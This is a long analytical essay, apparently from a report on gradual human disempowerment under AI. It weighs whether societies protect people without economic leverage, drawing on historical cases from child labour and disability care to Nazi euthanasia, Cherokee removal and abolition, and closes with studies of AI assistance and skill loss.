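American children lost their economic value and gained legal protection over much the same decades. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer described this change in *Pricing the Priceless Child* (1985), which covers roughly 1870 to 1930. Whaples (2005), in *Child Labor in the United States*, gives the share of children aged 10 to 15 who were in the labour force:

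| | 1880 | 1900 | 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boys | 32.5% | 26.1% | 6.4% |
| Girls | 12.2% | 6.4% | 2.9% |

Their earnings had been important. In a government survey of 1917–19, families with working children got 23% of their income from them.

Zelizer studied what courts, insurers and adoptive parents thought a child was worth. *The family is priceless* (Lazarus, 2009) recounts several of her cases. In 1896 a court ruled that a Georgia railway that had caused a two-year-old's death owed the parents nothing, because children of that age earn nothing. A jury awarded $5,000 to the father of another child run over that year, but the judge overturned the award, and the public was outraged. In 1979 a court ordered a clinic to pay $750,000 for the death of a three-year-old. Adoption changed in the same direction. In the 1870s, people who took in an unwanted baby expected to be paid, and fifty years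 later couples were paying thousands of dollars for a baby on the black market.

Zelizer's explanation is mainly cultural. Americans came to see children as sacred and thought it wrong to value them for their wages. Middle-class families already thought this way by the mid-nineteenth century, and laws on child labour and compulsory schooling then extended the same kind of childhood to the working class. This is a problem for the leverage account, which holds that being useless puts people in danger, because the reformers were trying to protect children by making them economically useless.

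### Whether protecting children was merely cheap

According to Whaples, most economic historians give the reformers less credit and think child labour declined mainly because parents earned more, education paid better and machines took over some of the jobs children had done. In 1916 Congress banned interstate trade in goods from factories that employed children under 14, but the Supreme Court struck the law down two years later. Congress did not pass a lasting national law until 1938, when few children still worked.

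State laws came earlier but may not have done much. Moehling (1999), in *State Child Labor Laws and the Decline of Child Labor*, studied minimum ages for factory work. Fewer thirteen-year-olds worked after their state set a minimum of fourteen, but fewer also worked where no such law covered them. She concluded that the limits contributed little to the long decline in child labor.

Some supporters of the laws also had selfish reasons. Doepke and Zilibotti (2005), in *The Macroeconomics of Child Labor Regulation*, point out that children competed with unskilled adults for work, so a ban could raise adult wages. If a ban would raise a man's pay by $3 a week and each of his working children earns $2, he gains $1 with one working child but loses $5 with four. In their model, parents have fewer children and send them to school once education pays well enough. When most unskilled workers have small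 families, a majority supports the ban. This fits the history fairly well, since unions campaigned for the laws while mill workers with large families often opposed them.

If the economic historians are right, Americans protected children at a time when it cost them little, which weakens the case as evidence of how societies treat people who are expensive to look after. But laws had some effect in places. Doepke and Zilibotti cite research showing that British inspectors enforced the Factory Act of 1833 and that the number of children in English cotton mills then fell significantly. American taxpayers also paid something, since forty states began giving cash to poor mothers, mostly widows, between 1910 and 1920 so that they could raise their children at home. *Carrots over Sticks?* (Anderson, Kornrich and Abdelhadi, 2023) found that child labour fell no faster where these payments were more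 generous, but states kept making them.

Parents had never looked after children only for their wages, either. Whaples cites the economic historian Lee Craig, who estimated what each member of a northern farm family added to its output in the mid-1800s. A child aged 7 to 12 added about $16 a year, 7% of what a man produced, and a teenage boy added $58. Children under 7 reduced output, probably because their mothers had less time for farm work. Most children, even "useful" ones, cost more to raise than they ever earned for their parents.

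### Future workers with little say

A defender of the leverage account could reply that children will be needed later. Bandelj and Spiegel (2022) argue in *Pricing the priceless child 2.0* that Americans now value children partly as future workers, and that parents and governments spend more and more on education to make them productive. Yet the share of 9-to-12-year-olds who reported doing paid work in a typical week fell from 12% in 1981 to practically zero by 2003.

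This probably explains some of what governments spend on schools. It doesn't explain the $750,000 award, since few parents today expect to live on their children's wages. Children also can't use their future work to bargain with the government for better schools.

As children became safer, they may also have lost some influence at home, because those who stayed at school instead of working had no wages. Working children had never had much influence. In New York in 1907, over 90% of unmarried women under 20 who lived at home and worked in factories and shops gave their parents all their pay. But in another study, *"She Has Suddenly Become Powerful"*, which Whaples summarises, Moehling found that families spent more on children's clothing when the children brought in more of the income.

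A well-treated child is relatively but not absolutely disempowered, by the definitions used for adults. She has food, a home and a doctor, but other people decide almost everything for her. Most of us think this is fine because adults know more than she does and she will grow out of it. Neither reason would reassure an adult permanently in the same position.

### People with intellectual disabilities

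People with severe intellectual disabilities are a better test than children. Some will never be able to understand a benefits form or hold a job, so nobody can be supporting them in the expectation that they will work later.

For much of the twentieth century, the American public feared and shunned people with intellectual disabilities as much as it did the insane, according to *"Forever Children" and Autonomous Citizens* (Bagnall and Eyal, 2016). Officials sent poor and immigrant teenagers to institutions as "mentally deficient", using truancy, drinking or epilepsy as a pretext. The share of American adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities living in large state institutions fell from 29.1% in 1967 to 0.7% in 2021, according to the Residential Information Systems Project's *RISP Data Bytes* (2025).

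Several things helped bring this about, including a 1972 television exposé of Willowbrook, a state school in New York, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. Bagnall and Eyal give most weight to parents. Around 1950, parents formed a national association and presented their sons and daughters as "forever children" who needed care and protection as well as freedom. Most of the people they spoke for were adults or soon would be, and the public had not been especially sympathetic to them before.

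Psychiatric patients are a useful comparison because the same 1963 law began the official effort to move both them and people with intellectual disabilities out of institutions. Psychiatric patients' families did not form a comparable national organisation until 1979. States emptied the psychiatric hospitals sooner, largely to pass the cost to the federal government, and built far fewer services to replace them. Many patients ended up in nursing homes, in jail or on the street, while people with intellectual disabilities have never made up a significant share of the homeless. By 1987, community services for people with developmental disabilities received 72% more money than those for psychiatric patients, although there were many more psychiatric patients.

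Neither account would have predicted this. Many psychiatric patients could work and understood their situation well, so they should have done better than people who could do neither. The comparison is imperfect, since reformers also put more emphasis on psychiatric patients' right to refuse treatment than on providing care. But it counts against the idea that societies protect unneeded people only when doing so is cheap. State funding for community services for people with developmental disabilities rose from about $500 million in 1977 to $3.2 billion in 1987.

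### From care to rights

After the parents' campaign won care, disabled people's own organisations campaigned for rights. Mexico proposed a convention at the United Nations in 2001. According to the UN's history of the talks, the group that drafted the text had 27 government representatives and 12 from non-governmental organisations. Disability groups could attend the later informal consultations, but only governments had the right to speak. The General Assembly adopted the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities in December 2006.

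One of the campaigners was Robert Martin, a New Zealander whose mother had sent him to an institution at 18 months old on a doctor's advice. Inclusion International's *The CRPD turns 20* describes him as the first person with an intellectual disability to address the UN during the negotiations. He helped secure Article 19, which recognises disabled people's equal right to live in the community and to choose where and with whom they live. Inclusion International, the network he represented, finds that people with intellectual disabilities do not yet fully enjoy this right in any country.

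Martin had influence and plainly understood the institutions he was fighting, but he was unusual. According to the Harvard Law School Project on Disability's *In Memory of Sir Robert Martin*, he remains the only person with an intellectual disability to have served on a UN human rights treaty body. Someone who cannot speak or follow a meeting has to rely on other people to say what she wants.

Good care does not necessarily give people more say in their lives. Martin warned that governments had sometimes replaced large institutions with small ones that controlled people just as much. A woman in a clean, well-staffed group home may be much safer than she would have been in Willowbrook, but the staff may still decide when she goes to bed and who visits her. Under Article 19, this violates her rights even if nobody harms her.

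The care that many people with severe intellectual disabilities now receive shows that people can be treated decently without being useful or understanding the system they depend on, although such people have suffered terribly at other times and still do in some places. It does not show that people can have influence without usefulness or understanding, because the parents who campaigned for them had jobs and votes and understood the system they wanted to change.

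### Retired people

Retired people are much better placed. Most understand their pensions reasonably well, and they can vote. They are included here because they still receive a great deal after employers stop needing them. Rich countries spend an average of about 8% of their national income on public pensions. The US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services estimated that health care in 2020 cost about $22,000 per person aged 65 or over, nearly two and a half times as much as per working-age adult.

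Voting can't fully explain why governments pay pensions to old people, although old people do vote more than the young. In the 2020 US presidential election, 76% of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51% of those aged 18 to 24, according to the Census Bureau. But when Britain began paying pensions to poor people over 70 in 1909, most of the recipients were women, who could not vote in parliamentary elections until 1918. *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?* (Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin, 2004) found that democracies did not spend noticeably more on pensions than other countries with similar incomes and similar numbers of old people.

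Pensions can also turn their recipients into voters who defend them. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the American state pension, gave older people the time, money and motive to become the country's most politically active age group. Votes may therefore better explain why pensions are hard to cut than why governments introduced them.

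Many retired people feel they earned their pensions through their contributions. This belief probably makes pensions more popular, but what people paid in does not reliably determine what they get. Ida May Fuller, the first American to receive a monthly Social Security cheque, had paid in $24.75 and lived to collect nearly $23,000. Ephram Nestor paid in for 19 years and lost his pension after the government deported him for having once belonged to the Communist Party. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the loss of his pension and held that contributors have no property right to their benefits.

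Family ties can also protect a group. A Bureau of Labor Statistics history of child labour notes that rural parents in the eighteenth century saw a newborn as an insurance policy for their old age. A state pension spreads the cost of supporting the old across all taxpayers. Workers who would otherwise have to support their own parents have a reason to vote for it, besides wanting a pension themselves one day. Many of the first British pensioners had sons who could vote, which may be why they did not need votes of their own.

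Unlike infants, retired people have some influence as well as protection, because they can help vote out a government that cuts their pensions. A person with advanced dementia may receive the same pension and better care, but she can no longer use her vote to defend either.

### How secure the protection is

Governments sometimes take protection away. Greece cut pensions repeatedly after 2010 under pressure from its foreign lenders, although pensioners were a large group of voters. CSG Midwest's *Child Labor Laws Revisited* (2026) reports that states in the American Midwest have been loosening some limits on child labour. The reversal is only partial, because these states have also been adding safeguards, such as limits on dangerous jobs and protections for children who appear in online videos.

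Doepke and Zilibotti's model suggests that bans on child labour tend to last because, once a ban is in place, parents choose to have smaller families and stop counting on their children's wages, so they have little reason to want it repealed. Disabled people have no such safeguard, because their support has to be funded again in every budget.

The Netherlands used to give people disabled from birth an allowance for life that kept them out of poverty. *Dismantling the welfare state* (Robeyns, 2018) describes how a coalition of the Labour Party and the conservative VVD ended the allowance, arguing that too many people were claiming it. The government expected disabled people to find ordinary jobs unless they had no earning capacity, and it would pay the difference between what their work was worth to an employer and the minimum wage. Many found no job. Robeyns, who opposed the reform, cites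 estimates that about 30,000 young adults who had left special schools had no work, education or allowance.

The next government proposed to let employers pay some disabled workers less than the minimum wage. The workers would have to apply to the state themselves for a supplement, which would bring their income only up to the level of welfare benefits. Suppose the minimum wage is 100, welfare is 70 and a woman's work is worth 40 to her employer. Under the existing rules she would receive 40 from the employer and 60 from the state, but under the proposal the state would add only 30. She would also build up a smaller pension, and would lose the supplement if she saved more than a small amount.

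The reform took the guarantee away from people who might be of some use to an employer, but those whom officials judged completely unable to work could still get support. This is hard to explain if governments abandon people simply because they are not needed. It also shows, however, that a lifelong promise may do little to protect people who can't make anyone keep it. The government dropped the minimum-wage proposal in September 2018, after disabled activists and others campaigned against it, but it did not bring back the old allowance.

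## Whether protection depends on someone else's bargaining power

The parents who won better care for people with intellectual disabilities had jobs and votes. A defender of the leverage account can argue from this that norms about looking after the helpless have worked only because the people who held them could make trouble for a government that broke them. Infants have parents, patients have families and churches, and animals have campaigners who vote. AI could make these protectors as unnecessary as the people and animals they protect. A mother whose work, taxes and consent nobody needs might still love her disabled son but be as unable to help him as he is to help himself.

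If this is right, it undermines a fairly comfortable future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which people's share of income from work falls towards zero but they live well on investments, redistribution or a basic income. That future requires somebody to keep making those payments. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023) adds that protectors may not come forward even while they still can, because people whose jobs are safe for now underestimate AI and so give little help to those already losing work to it.

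### Creatures that cannot make us feel their resentment

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume imagined that we lived among creatures that could reason but were so weak that they could never "make us feel the effects of their resentment". He thought that common humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice. They would keep their possessions only as long as we let them. In his view, rules of justice exist because they are useful to people who have to get along with one another, and we would have no use for rules that protected these creatures from us.

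The creatures are intelligent enough to understand and hate their position, but this does not help them. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that they can obey, hand over what they own and resent their low status.

Hume thought animals were plainly in this position. He added that Europeans had imagined themselves just as far above American Indians, and had thrown off the restraints "of justice, and even of humanity" in dealing with them. His example suggests that kindness alone may offer little protection.

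The philosopher David Gauthier developed a full theory along similar lines in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), parts of which appear in Farrelly's *Contemporary Political Theory* (2004). He treats morality as the terms that self-interested people would accept in a rational bargain. Each person accepts limits on what he does because he gains more from the others accepting them too. In a fair bargain, Gauthier argues, each side gives up an equal proportion of the most it could have hoped for. Once machines are so good that an employer and its workers have no gains left to divide, the employer has no reason under this theory to limit how it treats them, unless it can benefit from them in some other way.

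Gauthier acknowledged that his moral theory leaves some people out. People benefit from horses, he wrote, but do not cooperate with them, and among unequals the stronger party may do best by using force. He worried that modern medicine was transferring more and more benefits to people who lower the average level of well-being and who, under his theory, have no part in the moral agreement. He made an exception for the old because they had earned their care by working earlier. That exception would not cover someone who never got a first job because a machine was doing it.

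### What people are owed and what they get

Allen Buchanan attacked this view in *Justice as Reciprocity versus Subject-Centered Justice* (1990). If justice is reciprocity, people have rights only because of their "strategic capacities", meaning their ability to help or harm others. In *The Morality of Inclusion* (1993), Buchanan calls Hume's version negative, because it depends on the power to harm, and Gauthier's positive, because it depends on the power to benefit. Leverage takes the same two forms, since a strike withholds a benefit and a blockade does harm. Subject-centred justice instead bases rights on features of the person, such as her needs, whether or not she is useful to anyone.

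Buchanan shows how extreme the reciprocity view is, on which only people who can contribute have rights. If it covers all rights, an army would wrong nobody by testing bullets on people who could never contribute. He also points out that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how others have organised the work. A man with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability might do well in a band of hunters but be legally incompetent in a society that runs on written contracts. We cannot use the reciprocity view to judge whether the people who chose to rely on contracts treated him fairly.

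John Rawls, an influential theorist of justice, also rejected bargaining as a basis for it. Stark (2009), in *Contractarianism and cooperation*, illustrates why with an example in which Mary and Marty get $100 if they can agree how to split it. Mary hardly cares about the money and Marty is desperate, so she can hold out for $75. Both gain, but the split reflects only her stronger position. Other philosophers think contract theories can offer more protection than Gauthier's does. Cohen (2016), in *Contractarianism and Moral Standing Inegalitarianism*, argues that such theories can support decent treatment even for many animals.

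Buchanan seems right about what we owe people, but the leverage account is about how they will be treated. Gauthier could be wrong about morality and still be right about how governments behave towards people who can neither help nor harm them.

Self-interest might still protect people who have nothing to offer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013), Lawrence Becker argued that even selfish, hard-bargaining people would provide well for the disabled, since they or someone they love may become disabled. For example, a woman with a 2% chance of needing care that would be worth $500,000 to her should be willing to pay up to $10,000 for a guarantee of it. But a billionaire who can buy his own care gains nothing from the guarantee, and a farmer has no such reason to provide for horses, since he doesn't expect to become one.

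### The killing of disabled people in Nazi Germany

German patients had families, doctors and churches, but the Nazi government still killed many of them. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi "Euthanasia" Program*, the staff of a secret programme called T4 gassed 70,273 people, by their own count, at six sites between January 1940 and August 1941. Historians estimate that the killings took 250,000 lives by the end of the war, including those of at least 10,000 children.

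The Nazis had presented these people as an expense. Fandom's *Action T4* translates a poster from about 1938 that told Germans a man with a hereditary illness would cost the community 60,000 Reichsmarks over his lifetime, and that this was their money too. The forms that T4 sent to hospitals stressed each patient's capacity to work. A statistical report from Hartheim, one of the killing centres, calculated that the 70,273 deaths would save about 885 million Reichsmarks over ten years, or 1,260 a year per person.

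Besides saving money, the Nazis wanted to remove what they saw as bad heredity, and the forms singled out patients who were not of "German or related" blood. Britain and the United States needed such patients no more than Germany did, but their governments did not gas them. Being useless to the state left German patients exposed, but killing them also required an ideology and a dictatorship.

The best-known protest came from Clemens August von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster. After complaining to the authorities without effect, he told his congregation in a sermon on 3 August 1941 that 800 patients had gone from the hospital at Warstein. He asked whether people had a right to live only while others thought them productive, and could otherwise be killed like a lame horse or a cow that gives no milk. If so, he warned, old people and soldiers who came home crippled would be next.

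Supporters printed thousands of copies of Galen's sermon. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *German Bishop Condemns the Killing of People with Disabilities* explains that Hitler left Galen alone because he did not want an open clash with the Catholic Church, although the regime persecuted several lower-ranking priests who read the sermon aloud. Germany had invaded the Soviet Union six weeks before the sermon and needed Catholics in its army and factories. In late August, Hitler ordered the gassings to stop.

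This is roughly what the leverage account would predict. The priests and the bishop appealed to the same norm, but only the bishop was too risky to punish. The patients had no power of their own. The protest worked, to the extent that it did, because the regime feared trouble from people it needed. Some historians give the protest less credit, because by then T4 had killed roughly as many people as its planners had intended.

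The halt also achieved less than it seemed to, because the killing of children continued, and in August 1942 doctors and nurses began killing adults again with drugs and starvation and hid it better. Families and bishops could not use their influence against killings they did not know about. This supports the comprehension account, though it was the protectors rather than the patients who needed to understand what was happening.

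In occupied Poland and nearby areas, the SS and police had murdered some 30,000 patients by the autumn of 1941 to make room in the hospitals for ethnic German settlers. A Polish bishop could not have pressured Hitler by threatening him with the loss of Polish goodwill, because Hitler did not depend on it.

### Peoples whose land others wanted

The sociologist Erik Olin Wright distinguished two kinds of economic oppression in *Class Counts* (1997). In both, one group is better off because another is worse off, and it keeps the other group away from resources such as land. Exploiters also take the fruits of the other group's labour, so they need those people to stay alive and work. Non-exploitative oppressors take only the resources, and would be happier if the people vanished. Wright thought being needed gives exploited people some power that other oppressed people lack. For example, settlers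 in South Africa relied on African workers, while settlers in North America mostly wanted land.

The comparison is rough, because epidemics killed a far larger share of Native Americans than of Africans and left them badly outnumbered. A better test is what happened when the same peoples stopped being useful. *The Middle Ground* (1991), by the historian Richard White, describes the Great Lakes region, where the French and then the British needed Native peoples to supply furs and fight beside them. European officials gave presents, followed Native customs for settling murders and tolerated a good deal of defiance. After the War of 1812, Britain no longer needed these allies and the fur trade mattered less. American officials stopped compromising, and over the next few decades the government forced many of the same peoples off their land. These peoples had dealt with Europeans for nearly two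 centuries and surely understood them better than their ancestors had. However, demand for land also rose over the same period because more settlers had arrived.

The Cherokee of the American South-East had both understanding and allies. They adopted a written constitution in 1827 and published a newspaper in their own language. Missionaries and thousands of northern women petitioned Congress on behalf of Native peoples, but Congress passed the Indian Removal Act in 1830, by 102 votes to 97 in the House of Representatives. The Cherokee also took part in a legal fight against Georgia that ended with a Supreme Court ruling in their favour in 1832. Soldiers still rounded up most of the nation in 1838, and perhaps 4,000 of about 16,000 people died as a result of the removal.

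The narrow vote shows that many Americans took the norm seriously. The Cherokee's friends had leverage because they could vote and were as useful to the country as anyone else. This was not enough to protect the Cherokee, because the people who wanted their land had the same leverage and slightly more votes in Congress.

### Horses after the tractor

Working horses never had bargaining power, but people looked after them because they were valuable. *The Decline and Fall of the Horse*, a conference paper, notes that industrialisation at first pushed horse populations to their highest levels ever. Railways, for example, brought more goods to town than anyone could deliver without horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and lorries had taken over their work.

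Farmers reduced the number of horses mostly without cruelty, by breeding fewer foals and selling old animals for slaughter. The land that had grown their feed, around a quarter of American cropland, went to other uses. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the early 1980s that machines might displace human workers as they had displaced horses.

People differ from horses in ways that ought to help them. They can own property and vote, and other people think it is much worse to let a person starve than to stop breeding a horse. The population figures also do not measure how well the remaining horses live. Americans now keep between six and seven million, mostly for riding, racing and company, and many of these lead easier lives than a cab horse did in 1900. An individual can therefore do well as a luxury, but owners decide how many horses there will be, and the horses' welfare depends on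 riding staying popular.

### What Britain paid to end slavery

The abolition of slavery is the most important evidence that a norm can prevail even when it requires sacrifice. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up slavery because its Caribbean plantations were in decline. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that they were still valuable and growing when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) that the campaign against the trade cost Britain an average of about 1.8% of national income a year for sixty years. About 5,000 British people died in the campaign, mostly sailors who caught diseases off West Africa.

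Britain also paid £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending, to end slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s. Although this was a victory for a norm, Parliament gave all the money to the slaveholders, who could have blocked abolition. The law freed 800,000 people, but most of them had to keep working without pay for their former owners for several years.

The enslaved had some leverage of their own. Tens of thousands rebelled in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which made slavery look expensive to defend. But Kaufmann and Pape give most weight to British politics. Many opponents of slavery were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, and governments often needed their votes to stay in office. In the leverage account's terms, the Dissenters held bargaining power on behalf of the enslaved.

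This fits the argument that protectors must be needed, but that argument doesn't explain why the Dissenters cared. Governments listened to them because they had leverage, but the Dissenters could have used their votes to get lower taxes for themselves. Their religion led them to make the demands they did.

### Animals and the voters behind them

Animals have even less leverage than Hume's weak creatures, but laws protect some of them. The British Parliament passed an Act against cruelty to cattle and horses in 1822, when many adults still had no vote. In 1971 the US Congress protected wild horses, even though ranchers disliked them for eating grass that cattle could have eaten. The US government now spends more than $100 million a year on these horses.

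Such laws tend to be weakest where compliance would cost the most. For example, Americans slaughter more than nine billion chickens a year, and the federal humane slaughter law does not cover them.

Britain accepted a larger cost in 1999, when it banned keeping pregnant sows in narrow stalls. Most of its European competitors went on using the stalls and sold their cheaper pork in British shops. Over the next ten years, Britain's breeding herd shrank by about 40%. A strong pound and two outbreaks of livestock disease caused some of the decline, but farmers blamed much of it on the ban. Britain kept the ban anyway, and the European Union restricted the stalls from 2013.

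In 2018 nearly 63% of California voters backed Proposition 12, which set minimum space for pigs, calves and hens. The law also covered meat and eggs from other states, so California's competitors had to share the cost. Pork producers challenged it, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2023. California raises few pigs, so its voters were mostly imposing the rule on farmers elsewhere, which they could do because those farmers wanted to sell to them.

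In all these cases, the people who protected animals had power as voters or shoppers, which the animals lacked. But protection doesn't always depend on public pressure. The Nazi government passed one of the strictest animal protection laws in Europe in November 1933, after it had abolished competitive elections. The law was popular, but several Nazi leaders also cared about animals, and no voter could have forced them to act. In 1939 the same government began killing disabled children. Rulers who need nobody may therefore still protect the weak, but they will choose whom to protect.

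### Keeping a norm when rivals do not

A state that kept supporting people it did not need might have to compete with states that had stopped. Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, asks which duties depend on others doing their part. He thinks the duty to share the benefits of cooperation fairly lapses towards people who could reciprocate but won't, though not towards people who can't. The duties not to kill or torture people, and to rescue them when that takes little sacrifice, do not depend on reciprocity. On this view, a rival's cruelty would not excuse a government that let its own citizens starve.

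Lister also discusses Hume's example of a good man who falls among ruffians, and gives two reasons he might stop following rules that the others ignore. Following them could be futile, because rules of property bring peace only if most people follow them, or it could ruin him. Feeding people is not futile in this way, since a child who gets dinner is better off whatever the neighbouring country does. But it could ruin a country that does it alone, depending on how much it costs.

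Suppose two economies run by AI would each grow by 30% a year if they reinvested everything they could. If one does so and the other spends a fifth of that money on people, the second grows by 24% a year. After ten years it is 62% as large as its rival, which might then be able to conquer it or buy it up. If supporting people takes only 1% of the money, the second economy grows by 29.7% a year and is still 98% as large after ten years. In the worked example of Restrepo's model, the wages of the entire population came to 1% of output once computing power had grown enough. A very rich economy could therefore keep everyone comfortable without falling far behind, as long as people did not compete with data centres for scarce land and energy.

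Indifference would then be a greater threat than competition. The United States could easily afford to feed 26 million horses and mules today, but it doesn't because hardly anyone wants it to.

No historical case tests the whole argument, because every society so far has needed a large share of its people. Britain kept up its campaign against the slave trade for decades while rivals profited from it, but the campaigners could use their votes to put pressure on the government. The finding that democracies spend no more on pensions than similar dictatorships suggests that governments will look after the old even without pressure from voters. But those dictatorships still needed workers and soldiers, whose parents benefited from the pensions.

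Governments that come to get most of their revenue from taxing AI companies could provide a better test. Some severely disabled people have relatives who campaign for them, and others have nobody. If both groups kept their support for a generation after their government stopped needing ordinary people's work, taxes and military service, the norm would probably be protecting them. If people without relatives lost support first, the norm would have depended on the campaigners. If the relatives' campaigns were then ignored, the pessimists would also have been right that protectors lose their influence once they are no longer needed.

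## How losing work and losing understanding cause each other

Relatives who campaign for disabled people need to know what the government is doing and have some power over it. If losing their jobs also made them less able to follow policy, it would be hard to tell which loss had silenced them. Any attempt to find out whether lost work or lost understanding makes people lose control has this problem, because the test changes one factor while holding the other fixed, and in practice changing one may change the other.

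Automation could cause both losses separately. Software that takes over a tax office, for example, makes the clerks unnecessary and also produces decisions that nobody can follow. One loss could also lead to the other. People could lose their work first and then lose the understanding that the work gave them. Or they could keep their jobs but let software do more and more of the thinking until they no longer understand what they are doing, which would make them easy to replace.

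| Causal pattern | What people lose first | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Automation causes both losses | Either, or both together | Limiting automation. Restoring understanding alone would not restore leverage, or the reverse |
| Losing work causes loss of understanding | Work | Keeping people in jobs that teach them something, or teaching them elsewhere |
| Losing understanding causes loss of leverage | Understanding | Training and practice while people still have jobs |

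The last two can also form a loop, in which people who understand less lose their work and then understand even less.

### When automation causes both losses

Suppose a historian studies 200 trades, and machines took over 100 of them. Workers stopped understanding how their industry ran in 80 of the automated trades and 10 of the others. Among the automated trades, 80% lost their influence, and this rate was the same whether or not the workers still understood their industry. Among the others, 10% lost their influence, again regardless of understanding.

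Across the 200 trades, workers lost their influence in 72% of those where they stopped understanding the systems and in 23% of the others. The loss of understanding had no effect on influence in this example, though the historian might conclude from these figures that it did.

One can just as easily blame lost leverage for a loss of influence that ignorance caused. Even if ignorance were the only cause, trades that lost their leverage to machines would still tend to have less influence, because the same machines made the work harder to follow. A long list of groups that lost both leverage and understanding, and then lost influence, therefore gives little support to either explanation over the other.

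The historian could avoid the first mistake by comparing automated trades only with one another. It would also help to study groups that lost only leverage or only understanding, such as the handloom weavers, and cases where the change was sudden. When Wapping began printing without London's printers over a weekend in 1986, the printers lost their leverage but still knew their trade. Leverage and understanding are much harder to separate over a generation, since the children of displaced workers may never learn the trade.

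### What people learn about politics at work

Adam Smith feared that a man who spent his life on a few simple operations would become unable to judge his country's interests. *The Division of Understanding* (Bonomi, 2026) turns this worry into a mathematical model in which workers are also voters, and what they know about policy comes from their jobs.

His main example is a port. A customs specialist knows about inspections, a terminal operator knows how to load ships, and a coordinator knows how inspections, berths and railways fit together. The customs specialist can judge a new inspection rule at least as well as the coordinator can. But she would struggle to judge a plan to expand the port, because she knows nothing about railways and her knowledge of customs doesn't make up for that.

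In the model, a voter's understanding of an issue is

min(*s*/*u*)/*ℓ*

where *s* is the share of her knowledge that lies in a field, *u* is the share of the issue that depends on that field, and the minimum is over all the fields the issue involves. The number *ℓ* is larger for issues that combine more fields. Suppose an issue depends equally on three fields and *ℓ* is 2. A coordinator who knows all three equally well has an understanding of 0.5. A specialist scores 0, because she knows nothing about two of them.

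Voters who understand more are better at telling which candidate has good policies. If one candidate puts twice as much effort into her policies as her rival, a voter with an understanding of 0.5 supports her 59% of the time, compared with 50% for a voter with no understanding. When voters understand less, candidates gain less from good policies, so they put less effort into them.

Bonomi then assumes that AI replaces some workers and that all of those replaced find other jobs. In one of his examples, the economy has three equally important fields, and 16% of workers coordinate all three. The table uses his formulas to compare two cases in which AI saves the same amount of labour but in different places.

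| | Work in one field | Coordinate two fields | Coordinate all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 48% | 36% | 16% |
| AI replaces the broadest jobs | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| AI replaces specialists' work | 38% | 43% | 19% |

Output rises by 19% either way, but if AI takes the broadest jobs, nobody is left who understands an issue that spans all three fields. Bonomi proves more generally that automating from the broadest jobs downwards never raises voters' average understanding and can lower it, while automating from the narrowest jobs upwards does the reverse.

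Firms may well automate work in the worse order, because they use AI wherever it saves the most labour and employers don't pay extra for knowledge that is useful only at elections. If AI saves even slightly more labour in coordination than in specialist work, firms in the model will automate coordination, although people would be better off overall if firms did not.

This is a mild case of losing work, because everyone in the model still has a job. People lose one kind of work and the understanding that came with it, but keep the leverage of having labour to sell. Losing work altogether might do more damage, but people without jobs might also have more time to follow politics, a possibility the model does not consider.

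Voters may also need to know less than the model assumes, since many Californians voted well on car insurance by using the insurers' position as a guide. But Bonomi finds that advice can fail when politicians can direct spending to particular groups. Well-informed voters attract more of this spending, so they may withhold an analysis from everyone else even when it is free and easy to check.

Bonomi's survey evidence is consistent with his argument, but the effects are small. In a Dutch survey, people answered questions about family policy slightly more accurately when the questions were closer to their occupational knowledge. In a European Central Bank survey, people gave 2.6 percentage points more correct answers about inflation and the bank's role for each of two coordinating duties they had, such as supervising a team. The difference fell to 1.3 points when Bonomi compared the same people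 in different years. He doesn't claim that the duties caused the difference, since someone who becomes more ambitious might both seek a promotion and start reading about interest rates.

### What people learn when AI helps them

Experiments give better evidence on what people learn when AI does part of a task. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a code library they had never used. A random half could use an AI assistant that was able to write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*.

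The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, probably because people without AI had made more errors and had to fix them. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster. People who relied on AI to write or fix their code averaged under 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations averaged at least 65%. But these subgroups had only two to seven members each, and people chose how to use the assistant.

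Larger experiments have found smaller effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems, either with AI or without it, then took the AI away without warning and set three more problems. In the first experiment, the AI group solved 57% of these and the others 74%. But the researchers had dropped people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and AI could have helped weaker participants stay in. In the second experiment, they tested everyone before providing any AI, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who had mainly asked the AI for answers did worst, at 65%.

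Using AI can weaken people's skills, but the result can be different if they still do the work themselves. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial in which about 1,000 high-school students practised maths. Access to AI raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% in a later exam taken without it. In another trial, 968 people practised empathic communication while AI assessed and guided them, and their skill improved by nearly one standard deviation.

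It is less clear that AI makes experienced people lose existing skills. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a Polish study of 19 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards. But Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before, during and after they used AI, and found no loss of skill (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Neither study assigned AI at random, so differences between patients could have affected both results.

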